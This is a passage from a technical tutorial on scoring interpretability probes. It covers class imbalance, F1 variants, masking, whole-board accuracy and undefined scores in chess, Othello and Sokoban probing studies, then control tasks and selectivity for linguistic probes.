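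The share of empty squares depends on the game and the stage of play. A chess game begins with 32 of its 64 squares empty, and captures empty more. An Othello game begins with 60 of its 64 squares empty, and each move fills one, so 86% are empty after 5 moves and only 8% after 55.

Li and colleagues state in a footnote that guessing "empty" for every Othello square has a 47% error rate. They seem to have swapped error and accuracy. After move *t* the board holds 4 + *t* discs, which averages 34 over moves 1 to 59, so the guess is wrong on 34 of 64 squares, or 53%, close to the 52.95% they give for it in their main text. Either way it is a weak baseline, since a linear probe on an untrained copy of their network was wrong only 27 to 29% of the time. The same guess is much harder to beat in a chess endgame, where most squares are empty.

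### Precision, recall and F1

To score a single class, such as "white knight", the evaluator counts three kinds of cell. True positives (TP) are white knights that the probe labels as white knights. False positives (FP) are other cells that it labels as white knights, and false negatives (FN) are white knights that it labels as something else. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

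Precision is the share of the cells predicted to hold a white knight that really do, and recall is the share of real white knights that the probe finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either of them is low. None of the three formulas includes the true negatives, which here are all the cells that neither hold a white knight nor are predicted to. Thousands of correctly labelled empty squares therefore can't raise the F1 for white knights.

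With several classes, the evaluator has to combine the per-class scores. Macro F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, and balanced accuracy is the plain average of their recalls. Both give a class with ten examples as much weight as a class with ten thousand. Pooled F1, also called micro F1, adds up the TP, FP and FN across all classes, then applies the F1 formula once.

If each cell has one true label and gets one predicted label, pooled F1 over all the classes is just accuracy. Each wrong cell is a false positive for the class that the probe chose and a false negative for the true class. With *N* cells and *E* errors, the totals are therefore TP = *N* − *E* and FP = FN = *E*, and

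$$\text{pooled } F_1 = \frac{2(N - E)}{2(N - E) + E + E} = \frac{N - E}{N}$$

Pooled F1 over all classes equals accuracy, so switching from accuracy to pooled F1 does not correct for empty squares. The two scores differ if the evaluator leaves a class, usually "empty", out of the sums.

### Two probes with the same accuracy

Take a chess position with 10 pieces and 54 empty squares. Always answering "empty" is right on 54 of the 64 squares, or 84.4%.

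Probe B labels 5 of the 10 pieces as empty, and Probe C labels 5 empty squares as pieces. Neither makes any other errors, so each has an accuracy of 59/64, or 92.2%. The table compares them on other scores, treating all pieces as one class to simplify the arithmetic.

| Score | Always "empty" | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all squares | 84.4% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy with empty squares masked | 0% | 50% | 100% |
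| Precision for pieces | undefined | 100% | 66.7% |
| F1 for pieces | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| F1 for "empty" | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Macro F1 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% | 95.4% |

Masking the empty squares reveals B's weakness but hides all five of C's false pieces, because they are on squares that no longer count. A probe that reported a piece on every square would also score 100%, provided that it named the ten real ones correctly. The masked score measures how well the probe names pieces on squares already known to be occupied.

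Leaving the class "empty" out of the pooled sums is different from leaving out the empty squares, although papers may describe both as not scoring empty squares. When only the class is left out, all 64 squares still count, so a piece predicted on an empty square is still a false positive. In this example, the result is the F1 for pieces, which penalizes both false and missed pieces. It is 0.67 for B and 0.80 for C.

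Balanced accuracy also penalizes both, but it penalizes false pieces only lightly when many squares are empty, because it divides C's five errors by the 54 empty squares. If C had put false pieces on 15 empty squares instead of 5, most of the pieces it reported would be false. Its balanced accuracy would still be 86%, above B's 75%, but its F1 for pieces would fall to 0.57, below B's 0.67.

Such results are clearer with separate scores for occupancy and identity. The occupancy score gives precision and recall for "occupied", and the identity score is the share of occupied squares on which the probe names the right piece. B has 100% precision on occupancy but finds only half the pieces. C finds every piece, but a third of the squares it marks as occupied are empty.

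In Othello, the split would show that the linear probes for black, white and empty could detect empty squares but mostly couldn't tell black discs from white ones.

### What masking did in one chess study

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a mask directly in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They evaluated sparse autoencoders, which express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. To reconstruct a chessboard, they looked for features that indicated a given piece on a given square with at least 95% precision on training games. Whenever such a feature was active, they predicted that piece on that square.

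The scoring mask excluded empty squares and any piece still on its starting square. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so a predictor can reconstruct much of the board from the length of the transcript alone. The mask lowered the F1 of a linear probe on the trained network only from 0.99 to 0.98. But an autoencoder trained on the first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board, scored 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't.

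The drop from 0.99 to 0.98 means only that this probe was almost as good on moved pieces as on everything else. It doesn't show that masking is unnecessary, because nobody could have known the drop would be this small without running the masked test. For the first-layer autoencoder, the unmasked score was badly misleading.

F1 has a related weakness for yes-or-no properties, because it depends on which answer counts as positive and how common that answer is. If a property holds in a share π of positions, a predictor that always says yes has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). For a property that holds 75% of the time, its F1 is 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues found that linear probes on a randomly initialized network had an F1 of 0.85 for whether the player to move still has a queen and 0.00 for whether that player is in check, while probes on the trained network scored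 1.00 on both. Having a queen is common and being in check is rare, so base rates probably explain part of the difference between 0.85 and 0.00. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that some of these properties correlate with the move number, or with patterns in the notation such as the symbol for castling.

Masks can remove hard cases as well as easy ones. Karvonen first used regression to predict the white player's Elo rating, a number that measures playing strength. The average error was 150 points for the trained network and 215 for a random one. The gap was modest because most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900. Karvonen then switched to classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050 and left out everyone in between. The larger trained network reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for its random counterpart. The comparison is fair because both networks were tested on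 the same players, but the 90.5% is weak evidence of how well the probe would do on typical players, because the test excluded them.

### Class weights and balanced samples

Instead of changing the score, an evaluator can change the training. A common method multiplies the loss on each example by a weight that is inversely proportional to the size of its class,

$$w_c = \frac{N}{K\,n_c}$$

where *N* is the number of examples, *K* the number of classes and $n_c$ the number of examples in class *c*. With 10 pieces, 54 empty squares and two classes, a piece has a weight of 3.2 and an empty square a weight of 0.59. Accuracy computed with the same weights equals balanced accuracy.

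These weights change which mistakes the probe makes. Suppose that, given the activations, a square has probability *p* of being occupied. An unweighted probe predicts a piece if *p* is above 0.5. The weighted probe predicts one if 3.2*p* is greater than 0.59(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 0.156, the overall share of occupied squares. It therefore misses fewer pieces but predicts more pieces on squares that are empty. The weights make little difference when the activations clearly determine whether a square is occupied.

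Resampling to balance the classes may make a classifier worse at recognizing empty squares. *CVChess* (2025) describes a system that reads chess positions from photographs, and its baseline is a standard classifier trained on images of single squares. The classes ranged from 485 to 37,000 images, and resampling brought each one to 938. The baseline then got 68% of the images right but recognized only 41% of the empty squares. On a board with 54 empty squares, that rate would produce about 32 false pieces. The paper attributes the errors to low-contrast images, and rebalancing probably contributed. Resampling should come after splitting the data, because copies of the same image could otherwise end up in both the training and test sets.

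Sometimes the evaluator can build a balanced dataset. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained a linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations to sort moves into legal ones and three kinds of rule violation. They took positions from randomly generated legal games and substituted one illegal move of each kind, so all four classes were equally common. As expected, accuracy (0.776) and macro F1 (0.773) were then nearly equal. The weakest class, moves onto occupied squares, still had an F1 of only 0.64.

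Precision measured on a balanced test doesn't carry over to ordinary play. The two-class probe, which separates legal from illegal moves, had an accuracy of 0.89 on equal numbers of each. Suppose it is right 89% of the time on both classes, and 1% of the moves in actual use are illegal. In 10,000 moves, it would flag as illegal 89 of the 100 illegal ones and 1,089 of the 9,900 legal ones, so its precision would be under 8%.

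### Scores for each class

Per-class scores take more space than an average but are much more informative. Karvonen's probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly on a 16-layer network and 99.1% on an 8-layer one, compared with about 75% on randomly initialized versions. Karvonen fitted separate probes for White's and Black's moves, so the labels amounted to "mine" and "theirs". Karvonen also reports an F1 score for each of the 13 classes.

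| Network | Accuracy | F1 for "empty" | F1 for the 12 kinds of piece | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 0.997 | 0.983 to 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 0.993 | 0.973 to 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 16 layers, random | 74.7% | 0.818 | 0.473 to 0.667 | 0.59 |
| 8 layers, random | 75.0% | 0.821 | 0.480 to 0.684 | 0.60 |

The macro F1 in the last column is the average of the 13 published scores. The trained networks did well on every kind of piece, so empty squares are not the reason for their high accuracy. Empty squares do raise the accuracy of the random networks, and the gap between trained and random networks grows from about 25 points in accuracy to about 40 points in macro F1. Even so, an F1 of around 0.6 for some pieces is high for an untrained network. Pieces on their starting squares probably account for much of that score, since the probe on a random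 network had an F1 of only 0.26 when Karvonen and colleagues masked those pieces and the empty squares. The two studies average F1 differently, so this comparison is rough.

The probe targets for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares, have an even more dominant class. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned the game by trial and error plans ahead. For each square of the 8 × 8 grid, they probed for the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each target has five classes, the four directions and "never". Most squares are "never", so they used macro F1 instead of accuracy.

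The baseline probes were of the same kind but were trained on the raw observation (the contents of the squares) instead of the network's activations. In one version, each probe received a 3 × 3 patch centred on its square. The table gives that version's results for the player's own movements. The precision and recall figures in the appendix imply that about 80% of squares are labelled "never", and the accuracies in the table follow from that share.

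| Predictor | F1 for "never" | Average F1 for directions | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "never" | 0.89 | 0 | 0.18 | 80% |
| Probe on raw observation | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 84% |
| Probe on layer 3 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 96% |

The raw-observation baseline predicts "never" nearly as well as the probes of the network's activations, but it does far worse on the directions, which are the part of the target that describes a plan. Box pushes show the same pattern. About 90% of squares are "never", and the baseline scored 0.97 on that class, against 0.99 to 1.00 for the probes. On the directions it scored only 0.40 to 0.42, against 0.92 to 0.94. Macro F1 was a good choice here because it gave the probes a lead of 43 points. Accuracy would have ranked the predictors in the same order, but with a much less decisive-looking lead of 12 points.

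Macro F1 also has a drawback, since it gives each direction as much weight as "never" even though a direction covers only about 5% of the squares. In a small test set, a single mistake on a class with three examples can noticeably change the average, so an evaluator should print the number of examples next to each class's score.

The size of the grid also affects accuracy. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used similar targets on a 10 × 10 grid that includes the outer edge, where every tile is a wall. Neither the player nor a box can move onto those 36 tiles, so their label is always "never". If 80% of the inner squares are also "never", including the edge raises the accuracy of always guessing "never" from 80% to 87%. The F1 for a direction stays the same unless the probe wrongly predicts that direction on the edge. The paper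 reported F1 scores, computed for one class against all the rest, of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for player directions. These are lower than the scores of Bush and colleagues, but the test levels were harder and the networks differed.

### A baseline for each square

Always guessing the most common class is a poor baseline for a grid because some squares are occupied more often than others. Suppose half the squares on a board hold a piece in 80% of positions, and the other half in 20%. Overall, squares are occupied half the time, so always answering "empty" is right 50% of the time. A baseline that guesses each square's most common content also uses no information about the position, but it is right 80% of the time.

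The evaluator finds the most common content of each square in the training games and uses it as the guess for the test games. If a game changes steadily as it progresses, it makes sense to do this separately for each move number. In chess, such a baseline would predict rooks in their corners at move 5, because they are usually still there. The first-layer autoencoder got its 0.52 from this sort of regularity. Comparing a probe with this baseline is less drastic than masking the starting squares, because the probe still gets credit for detecting that a particular rook hasn't moved when most rooks have by then. In Othello, the list of squares where players have placed discs gives an even stronger baseline, which Garg uses as a floor.

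### Whole boards

A network that uses its representation of the board to choose a legal move may need nearly all of it to be right, and accuracy per square can give a false impression of how often that happens. If a probe gets 99.2% of squares right and its errors are independent, it gets a whole board right with probability

$$0.992^{64} \approx 0.60$$

The estimated share of perfect boards depends heavily on the assumption that errors on different squares are independent. An error rate of 0.8% per square means an average of 0.51 wrong squares per board. With that average, the share of perfect boards can be anywhere from 49%, if no board has more than one wrong square, to 99.2%, if every board with an error has all its squares wrong. If errors are independent, Karvonen's two trained networks would get 77% and 56% of boards entirely right, although their accuracies per square are nearly the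 same, at 99.6% and 99.1%.

Two systems that read chess positions from synthetic images differ in how much their errors cluster. *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) compares its own method with an earlier one, Chesscog, which first decides whether each square is occupied and then classifies the pieces.

| System | Squares right | Boards right | Boards right if errors were independent | Wrong squares per flawed board |
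|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 99.57% | 76.6% | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Chesscog | 99.77% | 93.9% | 86.3% | 2.4 |

The new method's errors are spread across boards almost as if errors on different squares were independent. Chesscog's errors are concentrated on fewer boards, so it gets more boards completely right than you would expect from its per-square accuracy. Some of Chesscog's lead comes from an easier task, because it is given the board's orientation, which the new method has to infer.

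Whole-board accuracy is most useful for comparing strong predictors. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can track a chess game from its moves, counts a board as correct only if all 64 squares are. Four kinds of model scored between 81.3% and 92.1%. If errors were independent, those scores would correspond to per-square accuracies of 99.68% and 99.87%, a difference few readers would think important. The benchmark's strictest score also requires the castling rights, the move counters and a few other details, which changes the ranking. Gated DeltaNet beats a transformer on whole-board accuracy, 87.4% to 81.3%, but loses on the strictest score, 61.2% to 72.9%, because it predicts the move counters poorly.

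Whole-board accuracy is useless for weak probes. A probe that gets 90% of squares right would get about one board in 850 entirely right, so it would look no better than a probe that had learned nothing. Whole-board accuracy also treats all errors alike. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a predicted board that is correct except for a missing king. Its square accuracy is 63/64, or 98.4%, but the position makes no sense in chess. Whole-board accuracy counts this board as wrong, but it would count a board with a misplaced pawn as equally wrong. The paper argues for a score that accounts for what a position allows the players to do.

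### Cells that never vary

For regression probes, Pearson *r* and R² are both undefined for any cell that has the same true value in every test position, because its variance is zero. This happens at the edge of the Sokoban grid. It can also happen in a small test set, even if the cell varies in the training data.

Software libraries handle a constant target differently. SciPy's Pearson function returns NaN ("not a number"), which the next step may skip or pass on. By default, scikit-learn's R² is 1 if every prediction is exactly right and 0 otherwise, so a rounding error in the last decimal place can change the score from 1 to 0.

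Suppose 44 cells of a board have an average R² of 0.60 and the other 20 never vary. The average for the whole board depends on what happens to those 20:

| Treatment of the 20 constant cells | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Counted as 0 | (44 × 0.60 + 20 × 0) / 64 | 0.41 |
| Counted as 1 | (44 × 0.60 + 20 × 1) / 64 | 0.73 |

The predictions are the same in all three rows. Dropping the constant cells is the most sensible option, because a cell that never varies gives no evidence of whether the probe can follow changes. The evaluator should say how many cells remain. Mean squared error is still worth reporting for the constant cells, because it is always defined and will reveal a probe that predicts discs inside a wall.

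Cells that rarely vary can also distort the average score. If a square is occupied in 2 of 1,000 positions, the variance of its occupancy is about 0.002. A probe whose predictions for that square are typically off by 0.1 has a mean squared error of about 0.01, which gives an R² of about −4. One such cell can cancel the scores of several good ones, so it is useful to report the median over cells too.

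### Undefined scores in published tables

Classification scores can be undefined too. If a probe never predicts a class, its precision for that class is 0/0. The weaker Sokoban baseline of Bush and colleagues, which received only the contents of the square in question, never predicted "up", "down" or "left" for the player's movements. The appendix lists its recall for these classes as 0 and its precision as 1.0000, which looks like an undefined value that the software replaced with 1.

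The paper's conclusions don't depend on this, because they are based on F1 scores, which are correctly 0 for all three classes. But averaging the precision column gives 0.82 for this baseline and 0.80 for the probe on the network's first layer, so the baseline seems to be ahead even though it can't recognize three of the four directions. Counting the undefined values as 0 lowers the baseline's average to 0.22.

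An average can also have the wrong denominator. Cao and colleagues used a score called coverage, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced for autoencoders. For each property of the board, such as "this square holds one of my discs", coverage takes the F1 of the single feature that best predicts it, then averages these F1s over all properties. Othello has 64 squares with three possible contents each, so there are 192 properties. Masking the empty squares leaves 128, but the code still divides by 192, so even a perfect autoencoder could score at most 128/192, or 0.667. Cao and colleagues noticed this and kept the uncorrected values so that readers could compare them with earlier results.

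This implies that the earlier results have the same flaw. If they do, one of their comparisons needs correcting. Karvonen and colleagues report a best coverage on Othello of 0.52 for autoencoders and 0.99 for linear probes. The 0.99 is above the cap, so it must have been calculated with a different denominator. Multiplying 0.52 by 1.5 gives 0.78, which would cut the gap between the autoencoders and the probes by more than half.

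### Classes missing from a fold

In cross-validation, a rare class may be absent from a test fold, especially if the evaluator keeps whole games together. Recall for that class is then 0/0. Its F1 is also undefined if the probe never predicts the class, but is 0 if the probe predicts it at all.

By default, scikit-learn computes macro F1 over the classes that appear in the true labels or the predictions. Suppose a fold contains no black queens and the other 12 classes of a chess probe each have an F1 of 0.90. If the probe never predicts a black queen, the macro F1 is 0.90. If it predicts one even once, the black queen class enters the average with an F1 of 0, and the macro F1 drops to about 0.83.

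To avoid this, the evaluator can add up each class's true positives, false positives and false negatives over all the folds and compute its F1 once from the totals. Every class that occurs in the data then has a defined recall. Bootstrapping by game has the same problem, because a resample may contain no examples of a rare class. In that case, the evaluator needs to decide in advance which classes to include and how to handle empty ones.

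### Pooling cells or averaging them

The last choice is whether to compute one score from all the cells together or to average separate scores for each cell or board. For example, suppose a probe finds all 30 pieces in one chess position and 2 of the 4 pieces in another, with no false positives. The F1 is 1 for the first board and 0.67 for the second, so the average over boards is 0.83. Pooling the pieces of both boards gives 0.97, because the crowded board counts for more. The average over boards is better for claims about typical positions, and the pooled score is better for claims about typical pieces.

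Pooling cells can inflate R², just as pooling datasets can. If half the squares on a board are occupied in 80% of positions and the other half in 20%, a regression probe can ignore the position and always predict 0.8 for the first half and 0.2 for the second. Its R² is 0 on each square but 0.36 when computed over all the squares together.

A third formula avoids both this and the division by zero:

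$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \mathrm{MSE}_c}{\sum_c s_c^2}$$

Here $\mathrm{MSE}_c$ is the mean squared error on cell *c*, and $s_c^2$ is the variance of that cell's true values around their own mean. The probe that ignores the position scores 0. A constant cell adds nothing to the denominator, but errors on it still lower the score. A cell that rarely varies no longer has its own tiny denominator, so it can't dominate the score. Cao and colleagues use a similar score to measure how well an autoencoder reproduces activations. Their version replaces the mean squared error with the variance of the errors, so it doesn't penalize predictions that are always too high by the same amount.

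## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe for parts of speech can score well on held-out sentences just by memorizing words' labels from training. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can do by memorization alone.

### A random label for each word type

Linguists distinguish a word type, such as "dog", from its occurrences in a text. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 labels, the control task works as follows:

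1. Draw a random label for each word type, with the same label frequencies as in the real data.
2. Give that label to every occurrence of the word, in training and test sentences alike, whatever the context.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind, with the same settings, on the same representations and the random labels.
4. Subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy.

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

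The network can't have learned the random labels, since the evaluator assigned them after the network was trained. A probe can predict them only by detecting which word is present and memorizing that word's label.

Dependency edges need a different kind of control task because the answer is another word in the same sentence, and sentences vary in length. In the real task, the probe picks the word that a given word depends on. In the control task, each word type is randomly assigned one of three answers: the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word. If "chased" gets the third, the right answer is "cats" in "the dog chased cats" and "home" in "the dog chased cats home".

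The control task has a ceiling, because a probe can't know the label of a word type that never appeared in training. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the ceiling for part of speech in closed form. The best strategy is to look up every known word and guess the most common label for the rest. If a share *u* of the test words is new and the most common label covers a share *m* of the words, this strategy has an accuracy of

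$$1 - u(1 - m)$$

With 3% new words and a most common label that covers 15%, the ceiling is about 97.5%.

### Similar accuracy, very different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, an early language model whose vectors depend on context. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores every pair of words with one matrix of weights. The table gives accuracies and selectivities in percentage points. The MLP probes have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the last two columns show selectivity after changes to the probes.

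| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity | With dropout | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edge | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edge | MLP, one layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
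| Dependency edge | MLP, two layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

(The paper's text gives 16.7 as the bilinear probe's selectivity without dropout, but its results table shows that this is the figure with dropout.)

In part-of-speech tagging, the one-layer MLP is more accurate than the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so its lead on the real task could come from its greater ability to memorize. In dependency edge prediction, the MLPs lead the bilinear probe by 3 to 5 points. Hewitt and Liang accept that an evaluator may prefer MLPs there, since a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some information about syntax.

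The linear probe's selectivity of 26.0 shows only that the probe has a limited ability to memorize arbitrary labels. It doesn't measure how much of the probe's accuracy is independent of word identity. Random labels are harder to memorize than real ones, because words with similar vectors usually share a part of speech but don't share a random label. A probe can therefore do badly on the control task and still get most of its part-of-speech accuracy from recognizing words.

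### Which limits on the probe helped

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of restricting the probes. Shrinking the hidden layer worked best for parts of speech. When the one-layer MLP had 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, its accuracy on the control task fell from 92.8 to 80.6, while its accuracy on the part-of-speech task fell by only 0.1 points. Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 also raised selectivity for parts of speech, but it lowered accuracy on dependency edges too much. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights as ridge regression does, was most useful for dependency edges, but only some strengths gave both high accuracy and high selectivity.

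Dropout, the most common restriction in earlier probing studies, sets a randomly chosen share of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training. It lowered the selectivity of both MLPs on parts of speech and, at the dropout rate in the table, changed their selectivity little on dependency edges. It raised selectivity for the linear and bilinear probes. Stopping training early had little effect on selectivity for parts of speech, but raised it for the MLPs on dependency edges.

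Dropout and early stopping are meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. Memorizing word types isn't overfitting, because the same words reappear in the test sentences with the same labels. These methods can therefore narrow the gap between training and test accuracy without making the probe more selective.

The number of weights is also a poor guide to how much a probe can memorize, so an evaluator has to run the control task to find out. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so the linear probe has 46,125 parameters, while the MLP with 10 hidden units has only 10,745. The MLP still memorized more, with a control accuracy of 80.6 against the linear probe's 71.2.

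Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes that linear and MLP probes make. The MLP was better at telling nouns from adjectives, as in "rental equipment", but it often mistook singular names that end in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. They suspect that the MLP detects plural endings and proper names separately and combines them, so that its output reflects a distinction the probed network doesn't make. Pimentel and colleagues discuss the same example, but they think an evaluator who uses the linear probe is more likely to misjudge what the representation contains, because the MLP makes fewer mistakes overall.

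### ELMo's layers change places

Several earlier studies found that part-of-speech probes do slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2%, against 96.6% on the second), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). The same was true of their one-layer MLP, which had an accuracy of 97.3% on the first layer and 97.0% on the second, and a selectivity of 4.5 on the first and 8.8 on the second.

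Their explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can identify words more easily there and use them to guess parts of speech. Hewitt's blog post about the paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), adds that the result doesn't confirm this explanation and only reopens the question of which layer is better.

That caution is right, because nearly all of the reversal comes from the control task. From the first layer to the second, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real task and by 6.0 points on the control task (from 71.2 to 65.2). The second layer has higher selectivity because words are harder to identify from it. A layer that had lost some word identity without encoding any more grammar could also have higher selectivity. The reversal is also less general than Hewitt and Liang suggest. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe's selectivity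 is 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, so the first layer has both higher accuracy and higher selectivity.

When selectivity ranks layers differently from accuracy, the evaluator should print both accuracies next to it, so that readers can see which one moved.

### When no type recurs in the test set

A control task can measure memorization only if types from the training set appear again in the test set. If every test type is new, its random label is independent of what the probe learned. A probe that predicts label *k* will then be right as often as *k* occurs, so its expected accuracy can't exceed the frequency of the most common label. Selectivity is then the real-task accuracy minus a control accuracy expected to be at or below chance, so it doesn't penalize a probe that memorized its whole training set.

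With R² the result is worse than uninformative. Predictions for new types have a Pearson *r* of about zero with their random targets, so the earlier decomposition of R² reduces to

$$R^2_{\text{control}} \approx -\left(\frac{\bar{p} - \bar{y}}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{s_p}{s_y}\right)^2$$

A probe that always predicts the mean has a control R² of about 0. A probe that has fitted noise in the training targets makes varied predictions, which push its control R² below 0. If its predictions on the control task are half as spread out as the targets, its control R² is about −0.25, and a real R² of 0.60 gives a selectivity of 0.85. A better-regularized probe with the same real R² and half that spread in its control predictions would have a selectivity of only 0.66, so the probe that overfits more appears more selective.

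*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) studied five versions of a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. Before answering, the model produces a series of vectors, called latents, that are trained to match relevant parts of the picture. Linear probes predicted the right answer, A to D, from the last latent and from the hidden state that produces the answer. The control task assigned a random letter to each of the 191 questions, and five-fold cross-validation kept the test questions out of training. Each question occurs only once, so memorizing the training letters couldn't help a probe on the test questions. With 2,048 input activations and about 153 training questions, the probes could fit almost any set of training labels, but this control can't reveal that.

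Expected control accuracy is 25%, so selectivity should be about the real accuracy minus 25 points. Zhang and colleagues state that, for all five versions, selectivity exceeded 25 points at the answer state and was below 10 at the latent. The real accuracies don't quite fit these claims. The weakest version scored 48.7% at the answer state, which implies a selectivity of about 23.7 points, and the strongest scored 41.9% at the latent, which implies about 16.9. Both claims can be true only if control accuracy was below 23.7% in the first case and above 31.9% in the second. With 191 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so the first is quite likely and the second is fairly unlikely.

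The majority baseline is more useful here than the control task. A is the right answer to 71 of the 191 questions, so always guessing A scores 37.2%. The control task doesn't reflect this imbalance because it drew all four letters with equal probability instead of matching their real frequencies. At the answer state, the probes beat the majority baseline by 11.5 to 31.9 points, while at the latent, four of the five fall below it. This comparison, unlike the control task, supports the paper's main claim that the answer is decodable from the answer state and hardly at all from the latent.

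Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two Pythia language models at 19 points during training. Five of the twelve targets were numbers describing how common a token is, either overall or after the one or two tokens before it. For these targets, they split the token sequences into non-overlapping training (80%) and test (20%) sets and drew control targets separately for each set. The control R² was negative throughout, so selectivity was higher than the real R² on all five targets. On some targets, selectivity exceeded 1, the maximum possible R².

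Wang and colleagues point out the cause themselves. It does little harm to their argument, because they use selectivity mainly to find when decodability rises fastest, and the control scores hardly changed during training. They claim that a signal in the network's gradients usually peaks before that rise. This held for 11 of the 12 targets in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one when they used selectivity, and for 10 in each when they used the real scores alone.

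Their control can't detect one shortcut. Every token in a test pair or triple also occurs in training, though the whole sequence doesn't, so the probe could learn a typical value for each token and apply it to new pairs. In the larger model, the best R² was 0.82 for the log-probability of a token given the one before it, but 0.63 when the target excluded how common the token is by itself. A suitable control would assign each token a random number and each pair the sum of its two tokens' numbers. Because those numbers would recur in the test set, the control score could rise above zero.

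### Why selectivity can be negative

Wang and colleagues also used seven classification targets, for which words do recur between the training and test sets. Two of these, dependency length and dependency depth, had negative selectivity at every point in training. Dependency length is the distance and direction from a word to the word it depends on, in nine bins. Dependency depth is the number of links between a word and the root of the sentence's tree, in twelve classes.

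Both properties depend heavily on the sentence. "Dog" may be one link from the root in one sentence and four in another, so its depth is hard to predict from the word alone. In the control task, "dog" has the same label everywhere, so identifying the word is enough to determine the label. Suppose a probe gets 60% on real depth and 85% on the control task, while the best guess from the word alone would get 40% on real depth. The probe's selectivity is −25 points, even though the representation supports better predictions of depth than the word alone does.

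Negative selectivity therefore means that the random labels are easier to predict than the real ones, and it isn't evidence that the property is missing. The same applies to the one-layer MLP's selectivity of −0.7 on dependency edges in Hewitt and Liang's study. Selectivity also can't be compared between targets, because a target that depends on the word alone has an advantage over one that depends on context. Changes in selectivity for one target are easier to interpret. Selectivity for both length and depth rose steadily during training, though Wang and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the timing.

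### Controls for numbers

For a regression probe, the evaluator draws a random value from the target's real distribution for each type, assigns it to every occurrence of that type, and compares R² instead of accuracy. Here too, the types must recur in the test set.

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used a simpler control. They probed ten language models for 58 properties of words, such as how concrete a word is or at what age people learn it. Each word had one vector per layer and one value for each property. For each estimate, they fitted ridge regression to 4,000 words with five-fold cross-validation, then shuffled the values among the words and refitted. Each word occurs once, so this is closer to a permutation test than to a control task. The shuffled R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting it raised every score.

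Subtracting the shuffled score also affected which layers came out best. In the five encoder models, which read text in both directions, the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity and 30% by R², compared with an even share of 20%. The two measures differ only by the shuffled score, so the difference must come from how badly the probes overfit shuffled values at each layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that late layers are poor places to look for such properties. This is well supported for the other five models, where the last fifth contained less than 1% of the best layers on both measures, but less so for the encoders.

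When each word has one value and the test words are new, memorization can't raise R², so the evaluator can compare it with zero directly. If the evaluator still wants the difference between the task and control R², it would be safer to count the control R² as zero when it is negative.

Undertraining probably explains the low R² of Martel and colleagues' acoustic probe, and it would distort a regression control too. In Wang and colleagues' study, the probe's offset could move by only about 1.5 during training, while the average target for single tokens was −6.9. In the smaller model, the real probe had an *r* of 0.91 and an R² of −2.99. Subtracting the training mean from the targets beforehand raised R² to 0.83 and hardly changed *r*. Without that step, the difference between the real and control R² would have reflected the offset more than what the probes had learned.

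### Controls for position

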